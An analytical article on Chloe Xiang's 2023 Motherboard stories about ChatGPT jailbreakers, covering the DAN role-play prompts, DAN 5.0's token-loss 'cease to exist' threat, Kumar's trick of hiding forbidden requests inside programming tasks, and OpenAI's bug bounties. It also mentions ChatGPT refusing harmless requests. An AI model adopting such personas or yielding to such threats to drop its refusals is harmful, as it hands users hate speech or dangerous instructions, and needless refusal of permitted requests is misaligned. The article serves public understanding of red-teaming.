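# Chloe Xiang's reporting on ChatGPT jailbreakers and the DAN prompts

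## Xiang, Motherboard and the first ChatGPT jailbreaks, to January 2023

In February and March 2023 Motherboard, the technology section of the news site Vice, published two stories about amateurs who wrote jailbreaks for ChatGPT, the chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The first story, *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, covered DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a family of prompts that told ChatGPT to play an AI without rules. The second, *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, came out after OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4. In it, jailbreakers argued that the public needs outsiders to test models whose values a company sets in private. The stories are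 still worth reading because they are an early record of jailbreaking in the jailbreakers' own words, and because the problem has continued since those prompts. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), a July 2026 entry in the intergovernmental body's AI incident monitor, lists ChatGPT among the chatbots whose refusals users can still get round.

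Only the March story is certainly by Chloe Xiang, a reporter who wrote for Motherboard until at least July 2023. Much of Xiang's work there was about companies and charities that tried AI on vulnerable people, or companies that would not explain how their AI worked. Vice's page of Xiang's stories includes one about Koko, a mental health nonprofit that found at-risk teenagers on Facebook and Tumblr and tested an unproven intervention on them without informed consent. Another, from the weeks around GPT-4's release, was about how little OpenAI had disclosed about the model. In May 2023 Xiang reported that an eating disorder helpline had fired its staff after they unionised and would hand the whole service to a chatbot on 1 June. A later Vice story reported that the helpline had switched the chatbot off by 30 May because of harmful responses.

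The jailbreaking stories belong with these. They rest on interviews, Reddit screenshots and a handful of prompts that Motherboard ran itself, which is enough to show that jailbreaks can work but not how often they do.

### How ChatGPT learned to refuse

A chatbot like ChatGPT is first pre-trained to predict text from a very large collection, and at this stage it has no rules to break. According to OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the model learns grammar, many facts and some reasoning ability during pre-training, along with some of the biases in the billions of sentences it learns from. Pre-training does not favour polite answers over vile ones, since both occur on the internet and the model learns to predict either. OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that a model at this point can take on all sorts of personas, and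 that later training aims at one of them, a helpful assistant.

That later training had a precedent in InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in January 2022. Its predecessor, GPT-3, tended to drift into descriptions of violence and to make things up. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT in two steps after the initial training, the first using "a few tens of thousands of examples" of text written by people. That is a tiny amount compared with the pre-training text. According to the explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the curated datasets used for fine-tuning are in general much smaller than the pre-training text.

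OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way, according to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). The company started with a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate higher. OpenAI sampled several alternative replies at a given point in a conversation and had trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a second model, called the reward model, which scores replies in line with the trainers' preferences. An algorithm then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher, and OpenAI repeated this process several times.

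The part of later training that teaches a pre-trained model to refuse harmful requests is usually called safety fine-tuning. The model learns to refuse from examples and from reviewers' ratings. OpenAI's reviewers worked from guidelines, some specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and some broad, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. If reviewers rate a refusal above a set of burglary instructions often enough, the model becomes more likely to refuse. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) cites a January 2023 Time investigation, which found that OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya to label toxic content so that ChatGPT could learn to detect and avoid it.

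ChatGPT also had a moderation filter, a separate check that flags or blocks a chatbot's inputs or outputs. According to OpenAI's launch post, the company used its Moderation API, a content-classifying service, to warn about or block certain kinds of unsafe text, and expected it to miss some cases and flag some harmless ones. Both Motherboard stories describe users getting past "moderation filters", but role-play prompts mostly defeat the model's training, since the model itself produced the apologetic refusals that users were trying to avoid.

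A refusal learned this way is a tendency, because OpenAI wrote no instruction into the program forbidding the subject. At each step the model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given all the text so far. Safety fine-tuning shifts those probabilities so that, after a blunt request for something dangerous, the opening words of a refusal become the most likely continuation. OpenAI compared the process to training a dog. It explained that it could not predict everything users would type, so it relied on the model to generalise from the reviewers' ratings to new inputs. It is hard to know in advance how far the model will generalise, and a request that asks for the same thing as the rated examples but looks very different may get a different response.

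OpenAI's own list of limitations supports this. In its launch post, the company warned that slightly rewording a prompt, or trying the same one again, could change ChatGPT's answer, and it conceded that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". By February 2023 it was acknowledging that ChatGPT refused some requests it should have answered and answered some it should have refused. One would expect both errors if refusing were a learned habit without clear limits. A fixed rule could also be badly drawn, but its result would not change when the same prompt was repeated.

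### Release day

By the end of 30 November, users had several ways to bypass ChatGPT's content filters. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry for that date titled *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*. It gathers eleven reports of people getting biased or harmful text out of ChatGPT, by giving it a persona among other means. One is a tweet by the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, who wrote that filters "appear to be bypassed with simple tricks, and superficially masked". James Vincent described the basic pattern in *OpenAI's new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*, an early review for The Verge. ChatGPT would decline a direct question about making napalm and explain why, but it might answer the same question inside a piece of fiction. Popular Science's *OpenAI's new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot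 takes*, published the same week, found the bot fairly good at avoiding controversy but still open to manipulation.

All of this evidence is anecdotal, because people posted the attempts that worked and nobody in those weeks was counting the ones that failed. But a few dozen screenshots are enough to show that ordinary users could get around the refusals without special tools, which was the only claim at issue.

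OpenAI did not hide the weakness either. It presented the release as a research preview and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its paid service. In the launch post, OpenAI said it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could occur in "non-adversarial conditions", when nobody was trying to cause them, and in reports that would help it understand new risks. Jailbreakers turned up in large numbers, although what they found fit at best the second category.

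In *A new AI game*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) turned getting past ChatGPT's refusals into a party game. The player first asks ChatGPT directly for ideas for crimes, is refused, and then tries to persuade it. Willison insisted on the direct request because it made the game harder. The model predicts its replies from the whole conversation, and one that begins with a refusal tends to continue with more. With enough persistence, ChatGPT began to comply, and further answers came more easily. The game shows how much a refusal depends on the text around the request. Willison suspected that OpenAI could not fix this, since a system that works by predicting the next word cannot learn *never* to produce a list of crimes. Even if no such guarantee is possible, failures might still become rare, though nobody could say how rare four days after the launch.

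Willison's 4 December post also mentions that people were already calling the activity "jailbreaking". The word came from iPhone owners, who had used it since 2007 for breaking Apple's restrictions on their own devices, usually to install apps that Apple had not approved. Fortune (2023) calls the chatbot sense an homage to that use and traces the spirit of jailbreaking further back, to hobbyists who reproduced the telephone network's control tones to make free calls. Motherboard's February story in Vice also made the comparison to iPhones.

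The comparison with jailbreaking a phone is good on motive but rather misleading on mechanism. Jailbreaking a phone changes its software, and the phone stays changed, whereas jailbreaking ChatGPT changes only the text of one conversation, and a new chat starts with the model's refusals intact. The definition of jailbreaking in Xiang's March story in Vice, "modifying a system to remove its restrictions and rules", therefore fits the phone better than the chatbot. Phone owners also have more control, because they can put off an update that would undo the jailbreak. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so a change there reaches every user at once.

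### The first DAN prompt

DAN appeared on Reddit in December 2022, in a post titled "DAN is my new friend" by the user walkerspider. He was a 22-year-old college student who gave The Washington Post only his first name, Walker, to avoid online harassment. He had started testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it, and got the idea from a forum where users were making the bot imitate a computer terminal or discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a teenage "mean girl". Hannah Getahun (2023) reported in *Breaking ChatGPT*, for Insider, that he was studying electrical engineering and that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of trial and error.

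Walker said he wanted DAN to be a neutral version of ChatGPT, while others on the forum were making deliberately "evil" ones. He saw his prompt as telling the bot to stop following its preset restrictions, not as asking for bad content. He thought some of those restrictions blocked things that "probably shouldn't have been restricted", and he also wanted to show that the restrictions were looser than they looked.

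The prompt told ChatGPT to act as a different AI that had no limits and to stay in that role. Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* reprinted exchanges in which ChatGPT replied twice, once in its usual manner and once as DAN. When asked for the time, ChatGPT declined to give it, but as DAN it gave an exact date and minute and falsely claimed that it could access any information it wanted. When asked about Hitler, ChatGPT offered no opinion, but as DAN it called its thoughts "complex and multifaceted" and went on to discuss historical context. Other users got DAN to blame the CIA for Kennedy's assassination and to name the day and minute in 2045 when AI would escape human control.

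Most of this is make-believe, and it is weak evidence for the idea, popular among DAN's users, that the prompt let a suppressed ChatGPT speak freely. Walker described the aim as telling the bot to "be your real self", but by Schulman's description of the training, there is no such self. The assistant and DAN are both personas that a pre-trained model can produce, drawing on the same internet text, which includes many rogue computers. The prompt did show that a paragraph of ordinary English could move the model off the persona OpenAI had trained it to keep.

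Xiang's March story wrongly calls DAN the "earliest known jailbreak" on GPT models. The launch-week reports describe people using fictional characters to get forbidden answers, and by 4 December the practice already had a following and its name. Walker, by his own account, was reacting to jailbroken versions of ChatGPT that he had seen on Reddit. Motherboard's February piece also mentions a previous role-play method, in which ChatGPT pretended to be a superintelligent AI assisting a villain. The technique was older than ChatGPT. Earlier in 2022, researchers at Anthropic, a rival AI company, had found that one of their own models would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, and they called this a roleplay attack. DAN differed in having a name and a short text that anyone could paste, alter and post again.

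Within days of Walker's post, some users found that the prompt had stopped working, or that ChatGPT still answered as DAN but refused certain questions, including ones about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT to block the jailbreak. OpenAI did not confirm this, but the suspicion was reasonable because its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Redditors reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the new versions DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. David Blunk, who came up with DAN 3.0, told Getahun that breaking the rules had a "fun side", especially for anyone in cybersecurity. He thought OpenAI was right to take responsibility for its model but had made it too restrictive.

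Ordinary users did not necessarily need any of these versions. On 1 February 2023, *It Was Smart for an AI* (Gaumond and Wittes, 2023), published on the legal site Lawfare, tested ChatGPT's assurance that it would not write offensive content and reported that the chatbot "keeps on writing bigoted content". Three days later, a Redditor posted DAN 5.0, which added a threat to the role-play, and the national press noticed.

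## The DAN story of February 2023

A Redditor called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on 4 February 2023, when the older versions were becoming less effective. Walker told The Washington Post that users had noticed it was no longer enough to ask ChatGPT to "pretend" to be DAN, and the new prompt was a response to that. It went viral, and CNBC covered it. Around the same time, SessionGloomy added a note to his post, which Tangermann quoted in *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT* for the news site Futurism. The chatbot seemed less willing to stay in the role, so SessionGloomy suspected that OpenAI had "nerfed", or weakened, DAN 5.0, though he had not confirmed this.

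On Tuesday 7 February, Redditors posted two successors, DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN"), which was only a few lines long. Motherboard's story in Vice, *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, covered all three prompts, reported that OpenAI appeared to have added more filters by that day, and called the exchange "something like an arms race". Tangermann already mentioned a DAN 7.0 the same day.

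The outputs that Motherboard collected ranged from rude jokes to propaganda. DAN swore when a user asked it to add one and one. It also listed 20 words common in racist and homophobic arguments online, called for a strong dictatorship in place of democracy, and described a secret society that was making a virus to control the population. The output closest to the headline, a statement that the chatbot fully endorses violence and discrimination, came from SessionGloomy, who gave it as an example of what DAN 5.0 could do. According to Getahun, DAN gave a similar answer after a user asked for something that would break OpenAI's guidelines. That answer is good evidence that the user had got past the refusals, but much weaker evidence of what the model would write about race or gender if nobody had asked it to be offensive.

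### The token game

DAN 5.0 kept the role-play and added a token system. DAN starts with 35 tokens and loses four each time it refuses a request on ethical grounds. If it runs out, which would happen on the ninth refusal, it will "cease to exist". SessionGloomy wrote that the system could "scare" ChatGPT into saying almost anything.

These tokens were only text in the conversation. No program subtracted four after a refusal or did anything when the total ran out, so ChatGPT could have refused fifty times and gone on answering. The Post called the threat "empty" because users cannot shut ChatGPT down.

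Yet users reported that ChatGPT went back to being DAN when they threatened to take tokens away. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that such models "aren't thinking" and only predict words. A character who faces death in a story usually gives in or pleads, so the model can produce a compliant reply as a plausible continuation of the threat without fearing anything.

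The token system may also have helped by giving the user a ready reply to a refusal. As Willison's party game had shown, a conversation that contains one refusal tends to produce more. The user could treat the refusal as a slip in the game and call for DAN to return, which might have made another refusal less likely. This is a guess, because neither Motherboard nor the Post compared the prompt with and without its tokens. The evidence that the threat mattered comes from SessionGloomy and other users who posted their results.

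SessionGloomy was fairly open about the prompt's faults. If a request was too obvious, he wrote, ChatGPT "snaps awake" and refuses to answer as DAN again. He also found that DAN made things up more often than ordinary ChatGPT did, even on basic topics, and could argue that the Earth is purple. In one of his screenshots, DAN said that aliens had landed on the White House lawn and were negotiating a new world order with the president. The "detailed predictions about future events" that he listed among DAN's abilities were therefore worthless. DAN's answers to forbidden factual questions were also unreliable, because a model playing a character who can do anything will give an answer whether or not it has a real one.

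### Motherboard's own attempt

Motherboard also tried the role-play. ChatGPT agreed to be DAN, but when Motherboard told it to say the worst word DAN knew, it replied that it was not programmed to be excessively harmful or disrespectful, "even as DAN". When Motherboard told it to reveal a government secret, it apologised and said that it had no access to classified information, again "even as DAN".

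ChatGPT had no government secrets to reveal, so its reply about them was true and hardly a refusal. The only surprise is that it didn't make something up, as it usually did when playing DAN. The reply about the worst word is more useful because it shows that the model could accept the persona and still decline a request, much as some of Walker's first users had found when they asked DAN about covid-19. Getting ChatGPT to call itself DAN therefore did not prove that a jailbreak had worked.

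Two requests are too few to show whether new filters were responsible. Motherboard did not specify which version of the prompt it used, and ChatGPT could answer the same prompt differently on another try. OpenAI declined to comment to Motherboard and also declined to comment on DAN to the Post. The report of additional filters on 7 February is therefore based on what people outside the company saw the chatbot do.

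### Why they did it

The creator of DAN 6.0 told Motherboard he had "lots of reasons". He disliked the "sociopolitical biases" he thought were built into ChatGPT, and said DAN made it easier for him and others to highlight them. He also wanted to help programmers improve ChatGPT by exposing its failures, and to remind everyone that there is always a way, usually an easy one, around "freedom restricting rules". He did not mention the secrecy of OpenAI's models, the main grievance in Xiang's March story.

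SessionGloomy gave Getahun a lighter explanation, saying that writing DAN 5.0 was "just a fun task", a chance to see whether he could bypass the filters and whether his post would be more popular than those of other DAN makers. He sounded more political in a later interview with Pero for the *Inverse* magazine feature *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*. He described jailbreaking as a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship by OpenAI", though he also called it something close to a hobby. Both accounts may well be true. People who enjoy getting around a rule often think it is a bad rule, and it is hard to tell from interviews whether the enjoyment or the objection came first.

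The DAN creators who spoke to Getahun generally agreed that some filters should exist, and Walker thought it "difficult to balance" a safe version of the model with one that could do anything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had some sympathy with them. In an interview that Pero quotes, he recalled jailbreaking an iPhone as a child and said people were jailbreaking ChatGPT because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give users enough control over it. More control might satisfy people who find the chatbot preachy, but it would do less for those who enjoy beating the filter or want to prove that every filter can fail.

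Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that OpenAI was treating the chatbot as "a data operation" and that users' queries were helping it build its guardrails. If so, jailbreakers helped OpenAI whether they meant to or not. But anyone who finds a jailbreak prompt on a public forum can also use it before the company responds.

### Was it bias?

Motherboard rejected the DAN 6.0 creator's complaint about bias, replying that what he called bias came from moderation tools that stop the model from promoting hate speech and conspiracy theories. The model needs these tools because it learned from internet text, and the biases in that text tend to be racist and sexist. As an example, Motherboard cited ChatGPT's answer that a person should be tortured if they came from North Korea, Syria or Iran. It linked the complaint to right-wing influencers who called ChatGPT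 "woke", and to conservatives who had tried to make the chatbot use a racial slur by inventing a scenario in which only the slur could prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Motherboard was right that a model picks up prejudice in pre-training and that safety fine-tuning holds some of it back. But its claim that the chatbot had "simply been prevented from lying and spreading harm to marginalized communities" was too strong. ChatGPT regularly stated falsehoods without any jailbreak. Training that blocks hateful text may also have other effects. For example, a chatbot might refuse to insult an ethnic group, and also agree to praise one party's leader but not the other's. The same fine-tuning could produce both behaviors, and only the refusal to insult would count as protection against harm.

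On 16 February, nine days after DAN 6.0 appeared, OpenAI conceded part of the complaint in a post. It wrote that users had shared outputs they considered "politically biased, offensive, or otherwise objectionable", and that in many cases their concerns were valid and had uncovered real limitations. It called any biases that emerged from its training process "bugs, not features". OpenAI acknowledged that bias could come from its reviewers as well as from internet text. It promised reviewers clearer instructions about the pitfalls of bias and about controversial figures, and said it was working on a way to share aggregated demographic information about them, since the make-up of the group could also introduce bias.

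This complicates Motherboard's reply, because those reviewers' ratings were part of the protection it was defending. It does not vindicate the creator of DAN 6.0 either. OpenAI did not say how many of the valid complaints were about politics or which way the outputs leaned, and its guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group. ChatGPT could have had a political slant without OpenAI intending it.

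DAN was also a poor tool for exposing political bias. A user who sees ChatGPT decline a question and DAN answer it learns only that training blocked the answer. To show a political slant, the user would have to repeatedly ask the ordinary chatbot matching questions about the left and the right, then compare the replies. DAN's own opinions are as made up as the aliens on the White House lawn, so they are not evidence of bias.

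Later research supports Motherboard's account of what the guardrails hold back, but not its view that they are *simply* protection. In *Autocompleting inequality* (2025), Zajko examined documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published about fine-tuning, and experimented with prompts. Zajko describes a cycle, close to Motherboard's account, in which models learn social inequalities from their training data, human feedback partly neutralises them, jailbreaking brings them back, and developers neutralise them again. But Zajko also argues that the guardrails carry a particular, liberal idea of equality, centred on equal treatment by gender and race, and that companies build them mainly to protect their products from scandal. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce racist and sexist text. If Zajko is right, a jailbreaker who says that ChatGPT has someone's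 values in it is correct, even if most people would defend those values. Zajko's prompting was too informal to count as an audit, so the argument rests mostly on what the companies wrote about their own work.

*Just Asking Questions* (2025) looked at how chatbots respond to questions about conspiracy theories and found that their guardrails differ markedly between models and theories. The chatbots were particularly likely to disapprove of questions that falsely implicated Israel in the 9/11 attacks. Even Grok Mini, a model with a "Fun Mode", did not treat that claim as having two sides. The chatbots also strongly disapproved of an antisemitic question about the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory, while they more often responded to an anti-Muslim one by recommending reliable sources against it. These results fit Motherboard's view that the filters guard against attacks on groups of people.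 However, the differences between models suggest that the amount of protection depends on each company's choices, which users can reasonably dispute.

The study also describes an episode that Motherboard's explanation could not cover. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to harmless, unrelated questions. Whatever caused that, it was not a filter against hate speech, so a chatbot can keep raising a political topic for reasons that have nothing to do with preventing harm. However, neither Zajko nor *Just Asking Questions* measured whether chatbots lean left or right on ordinary political questions such as tax. Motherboard's reply did not refute the DAN 6.0 creator's view of ChatGPT's politics in February 2023, which may have been right even though his prompt could not show it.

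### Jernite's argument

The most technical argument in Motherboard's story comes from Yacine Jernite, who led work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Jernite said the DAN prompts showed that "post-hoc interventions" for safety, which developers add after training a model, are "inherently limited". If developers train a model on text full of social biases and toxic content, it will be hard to keep the model from reproducing them.

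On this view, the model can still write abusive text after safety fine-tuning, and an unusual enough prompt may bring it out. Kevin Liu, who had gotten Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions that same month, similarly told the Post that many safeguards felt "a little tacked-on" to a system that keeps its hazardous capabilities.

Motherboard's own attempt shows why a modest word like "limited" is appropriate. ChatGPT played DAN but still would not say the worst word it knew, so an intervention after training can stop some requests even when the user has a jailbreak. Jernite claims that developers cannot expect it to stop all of them.

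Jernite said developers could instead start earlier, by creating training data that does not contain people being abusive, but that this was much more onerous and expensive. For Jernite, the choice depends on whether a developer cares more about "really impressive outputs that you can sell to people" or about a model trained from the beginning to be helpful and safer. Zajko's argument complicates that choice a little, since a company that fears a scandal also has a commercial reason to want safety. But fine-tuning serves that purpose and costs less, as long as the failures are rare or harmless enough for customers to tolerate.

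Better training data might have left the model with fewer slurs to repeat and fewer conspiracy theories to imitate, but it would not have prevented everything DAN did. A model trained only on decent text can still invent a landing on the White House lawn, because that only requires writing fiction and following a role-play prompt. Excluding racist language from the training data would also make a model less useful to people who moderate forums or study propaganda, because it would be worse at recognising such language.

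## The GPT-4 story of March 2023 and the case against closed AI

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Sam Altman called it the company's "most capable and aligned model yet". Two days later, a student named Alex Albert announced on Twitter that he had helped create a jailbreak that got around GPT-4's content filters every time. Xiang's March story in Vice is about Albert and Vaibhav Kumar, another student, who had supplied the idea. They complained about secrecy and had specific demands for OpenAI, whereas the creator of DAN 6.0 had complained about bias.

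Albert was 22 and studied computer science at the University of Washington. Early in 2023 he set up Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums. Visitors could add their own prompts and vote on how well each one worked, as Metz reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023). Albert made the video game comparison quoted in the headline, so he enjoyed the puzzle, as SessionGloomy had.

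Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, hid a forbidden request inside a programming task that the model would try to help with. Xiang's story says he came up with this technique less than two days after GPT-4's release, but it seems to be older. Kumar told Tech Monitor that it "worked again" on GPT-4. He also said he had emailed OpenAI about his workarounds and heard nothing until his prompts spread on Reddit and Twitter. Albert (2023) wrote in *Report #5*, an issue of his newsletter, that Kumar had tried to contact the company weeks before the announcement. If they are right, OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a weakness that a student had already tried to report.

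Both students thought GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. Albert told VentureBeat that fewer than about 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued worked on it. He overstated the change when he told Xiang that GPT-4 no longer allowed role-play jailbreaks, since Metz found in April that an old role-play prompt still worked occasionally. That month Albert wrote a new jailbreak in under ten minutes, which made him doubt that GPT-4 was as hard to jailbreak as he had thought. OpenAI had made the model much more resistant to known prompts, but new ones could still be easy to find.

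Motherboard ran Kumar's prompts a week after he sent them. He said they had originally produced arguments that Mexicans should be deported and that atheists are immoral, as well as instructions for self-harm. Instead of one set of self-harm instructions, GPT-4 now gave advice on overcoming an addiction to prescription pills. Its answer about atheists still began with the claim that people should shun them, but ended with a call for tolerance.

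Xiang inferred that OpenAI had patched the jailbreak and wrote that readers could tell the responses "have been edited". A patch is plausible, but "edited" is misleading, because GPT-4 generates each reply from scratch and further safety fine-tuning could make it change direction halfway through. Xiang also compared outputs that Kumar reported with outputs that Motherboard saw, with no count of how often either ran each prompt, so some of the difference may be chance. Kumar was pleased and said his attack could no longer easily produce hate speech about minority groups.

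Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI also had a team do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. One member, the AI researcher Aviv Ovadya, tweeted that red-teaming was "incredibly important" but that he was increasingly concerned it was "far from sufficient". Xiang presented this as "team members" saying that OpenAI's approach was not enough, but the tweet she quoted is from one person and is about red-teaming in general. His view is also a problem for the jailbreakers, who wanted more red-teaming.

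### Hidden values and hidden code

Albert argues that AI companies decide a model's values in private, so the public won't be able to tell what values a much more powerful "GPT-X" has when it arrives. Since the companies will not explain those values, outsiders can learn about them only by probing the models they can already use. He says they should do this now, while a failure means bad words or "terrible instructions" for hacking, because the same failure in a later model would do more damage. Kumar likewise said that the harm from a jailbreak could quickly multiply as a model reaches more people and controls more software.

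Xiang's headline describes the amateurs as preventing a "closed-source AI dystopia", but neither student uses those words in the story. Closed source means that the developer keeps a model's weights, training data and methods private. Albert's narrower objection was to OpenAI determining what the model can and can't say. He demanded that the company be "transparent and very specific about what their values are" and allow more public input. He did not ask for the weights, which would not have answered his question anyway, because they are billions of numbers and nobody can read a policy on hate speech off them. A company could also publish its rules while keeping its weights secret.

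Xiang makes the broader case against closed AI in two other stories. *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be* (Xiang, 2023) traces the company from its founding in 2015 as a nonprofit that would encourage researchers to share papers and code. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped profit" arm, which could pay investors up to 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft invested $1 billion soon afterwards. In 2020 OpenAI launched GPT-3 without releasing the model, and customers used it through OpenAI's servers. Its stated reasons included funding research and being able to respond to misuse.

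The second story, Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, came out the week OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI's 98-page technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. Ben Schmidt of Nomic objected that without the data nobody could know what biases the model had or decide where not to use it. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face said that, as a scientist, she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate.

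Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the secrecy by citing competition and safety. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and many others wanted to do the same. He also said safety gets complicated whenever models reach a new level of capability. He said "we were wrong" about OpenAI's earlier openness, and he expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, replied that others with the resources could do what OpenAI was doing, and that the company was just protecting its market. Schmidt suspected that OpenAI was also hiding its training data to make itself harder to sue for copyright infringement.

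Sutskever's reasons for secrecy are better than his critics allowed, at least when applied to the model's weights. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals out of it, and OpenAI could patch Kumar's jailbreak for every user only because the model ran on its own computers. But neither reason does much to justify secrecy about values. A rival would learn almost nothing about building GPT-4 from OpenAI's policy on political questions. Publishing very detailed rules might help a few people find gaps in them, which is a reason to withhold some details.

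Xiang wrote in February that nobody could say exactly why the jailbreaks worked, because OpenAI had not shared the model's code. She added that OpenAI itself probably did not fully understand the model. Sharing the code would therefore not necessarily have explained the jailbreaks.

### What a jailbreak can reveal

Albert's argument also assumes that people can learn a model's values by probing it. He wrote in his newsletter that jailbreaks expose the "base model", the pre-trained model before fine-tuning, and so reveal the biases that fine-tuning adds. Andrea Miotti, head of AI policy at the startup Conjecture, told Tech Monitor that companies' later training works only at the "outer layer", a view close to Jernite's.

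On that account, a jailbroken answer is poor evidence of what OpenAI decided, because it is the kind of text OpenAI was trying to suppress. It does not cleanly show how the base model behaves either. Kumar's jailbreak relied on GPT-4's tendency to help with code, which came from the later training. He explained that developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and that his prompt set one aim against the other. His jailbreak is therefore evidence of a limit in that training.

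As with DAN, the ordinary chatbot's refusals are better evidence of a company's values than its jailbroken answers are. When Riedl asked ChatGPT who would win the American men's college basketball tournament, it declined to predict a winner, which showed how cautious OpenAI's training had made it. He then used a jailbreak to get a prediction, which was wrong and added little to what the refusal had shown about OpenAI.

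A jailbreak may be more informative when it works on one subject and fails on another. In Motherboard's retest, GPT-4 still began by condemning atheists, while Kumar had trouble getting hate speech about LGBT people. Perhaps OpenAI cared more about preventing the latter or had more training examples of it, but a tester outside the company could not tell which.

The claim that it is better to find flaws early is true only if someone can fix them and the fixes carry over to later models. Most of Albert's old jailbreaks did fail on GPT-4, which is encouraging. But Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, told Tech Monitor that he saw no plausible way of stopping jailbreaks, and took this as a reason to perhaps pause the development of such models. If Osborne was right, more jailbreakers would expose more flaws but would not lead to a way of preventing jailbreaks.

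### Whether publishing helps abusers

Security researchers often report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. Albert posted his jailbreak straight away, and some readers asked him why. He answered that OpenAI already knew about many of these weaknesses, and that a jailbreak was much less serious than a flaw exposing users' personal data, which people should certainly report privately. He also thought that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would find many more methods than ten researchers in a lab, and that they needed to see each other's work. He added that jailbreaks were "flashy" and could interest people who would never read a technical forum, and his tweet had over 1.4 million views.

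Kumar's unanswered email supports Albert's case, because OpenAI seems to have responded to publicity but not to a private report. But Albert's defence depends on the answers being fairly harmless, and he expected later models to be more dangerous, which would make publishing at once harder to justify. Jailbreak Chat also ranked prompts by how well they worked, which is as useful to abusers as to testers. One user sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4 to explain how to make an incendiary weapon.

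Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that most of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior", though people could use it in less playful ways. Neither Metz nor Xiang identified anyone who had used a published jailbreak to cause harm. That is only slightly reassuring, since anyone who had done so would have little reason to tell a reporter.

OpenAI did not answer Xiang's request for comment, but its president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Albert's tweet on 16 March, writing that "democratized red teaming" was one reason OpenAI released its models and that the company was considering a bounty programme. In April a spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did. However, it would warn or suspend users who kept entering prompts that violated its policies, and might ban them, so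 jailbreakers had reason to be unsure how it would treat them.

### The bug bounty

Kumar had asked for a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and a few weeks later OpenAI (2023) announced one. From 11 April it offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws. According to SC Media, it rewarded 14 reports on its first day, but jailbreaks were "strictly out of scope". In the rules quoted by TechTarget, OpenAI explains that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and directs people to an unpaid reporting form.

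Albert (2023), in *Report 8*, called this "lip service". He guessed that OpenAI was happy to get the work free, did not consider jailbreaks a major concern, and could not pay for endless variations. But OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content, so Albert argued that it must have had a finite set of test requests and could pay people whose jailbreaks went into the next set. The 82% figure covered prohibited requests in general, so it does not show that OpenAI had a good sample of jailbreaks. Still, his proposal would have given OpenAI a clear test for which variations to pay for.

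OpenAI later did something similar for biology. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that could get GPT-5 to answer all ten questions in a set on biological and chemical safety. In July 2026 the company made the bounty an ongoing private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

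The general demand is still unmet. When OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it again excluded jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Those examples cover most of what DAN did and probably some of what Kumar's prompts did. The private programmes pay for much more serious findings, but their non-disclosure agreements fit badly with Albert's idea that jailbreakers should build on each other's work in public.

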